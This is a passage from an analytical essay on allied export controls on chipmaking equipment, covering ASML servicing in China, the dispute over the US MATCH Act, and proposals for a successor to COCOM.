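Other governments have therefore acted through their own laws. The United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022. Japan followed with rules on 23 types of equipment from 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines from 1 September, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*. Chinese companies stockpiled DUV machines in the nine to eleven months between the American rules and the Japanese and Dutch ones. South Korea had no controls of its own when Lind and Mastanduno wrote, though its companies had cut exports of advanced chips to comply with American rules.

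The Dutch added some measuring and inspection equipment to their national export controls in April 2025. Tom's Hardware noted that ASML would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences. National rules can thus bring Dutch policy closer to American policy while leaving licensing decisions to the Dutch government.

Allied controls still leave a large gap in servicing. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ChinaTalk reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron still can. Servicing probably matters more than new sales. Two Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months.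 As with the old Crays, buyers of lithography machines depend on the maker after delivery.

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close the gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China, restrict servicing for SMIC and other named Chinese companies, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, Washington would extend its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology.

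In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government called this reach unacceptable between partners. The government prefers to judge licences case by case. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Dutch officials also fear that a ban would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. Critics ask why ASML should stop serving Chinese customers while Nvidia sells them advanced chips.

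The dispute supports Lind and Mastanduno's prediction that Washington would pressure its allies and that they would resent it. It does not yet show that the coalition is breaking up, because the bill had not become law and the Dutch were objecting to an American order while keeping their own controls in place. Earlier pressure had worked. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to its limits only "under significant duress".

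### Proposals for a new COCOM

Wolf and Weinstein (2022) argued that the joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had created an opportunity for a new export control body. They proposed that a core group of "techno-democracies" coordinate controls for national security, economic security and human rights, which they thought the four existing international regimes could not do. Wolf made a similar case to a Senate committee in February 2023, in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

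Marks calls for a new COCOM with effective enforcement, arguing that export controls played a critical part in winning the Cold War. He cites visitors to Russia after 1989 who found a society that looked like America in the early 1950s, but central planning could explain that at least as well. He also accepts that the embargo worked partly because the Soviet Union and China chose to isolate themselves, and a new COCOM could not recreate that isolation.

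Galeev and Sastry write that COCOM worked "for all intents and purposes", but later in the essay allow that its results may have been mixed. Lind and Mastanduno take a more negative view, but accept that the controls plausibly helped the West keep its lead. Both pairs conclude that governments should control a few critical technologies and invest in innovation at home. The record favours Galeev and Sastry's view on supercomputers and Lind and Mastanduno's on chips and machine tools.

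Vaughan and Feng, replying to Wolf and Weinstein, predicted that a new body would have narrower support and less severe restrictions than COCOM, because China trades much more with American allies than the Soviet Union did and threatens many of them less. The Elcano Royal Institute (2024), a Spanish think tank, preferred to keep the existing regimes, add coordination among like-minded suppliers and seek support from other countries.

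Lind and Mastanduno oppose any formal body because they think it would force governments to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. They also expect the United States to add other aims to it, as Wolf and Weinstein's inclusion of human rights suggests. But in the same article they blame the lack of an institution for the delays that let China stockpile machines. COCOM began as secret talks among three governments, and a similarly small, private arrangement between the American, Dutch and Japanese governments could reduce those delays without asking South Korea or Germany to take sides.

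The United States may be the obstacle to a real successor to COCOM, because a veto like COCOM's would apply to American exports too. Under COCOM, the United States raised the most objections and also used the most exceptions. With a similar veto today, the United States could have blocked the servicing of ASML's machines in China, but the Netherlands could also have blocked the sale of H200s there. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States influence over its allies' exports but gives those allies no influence over American exports.
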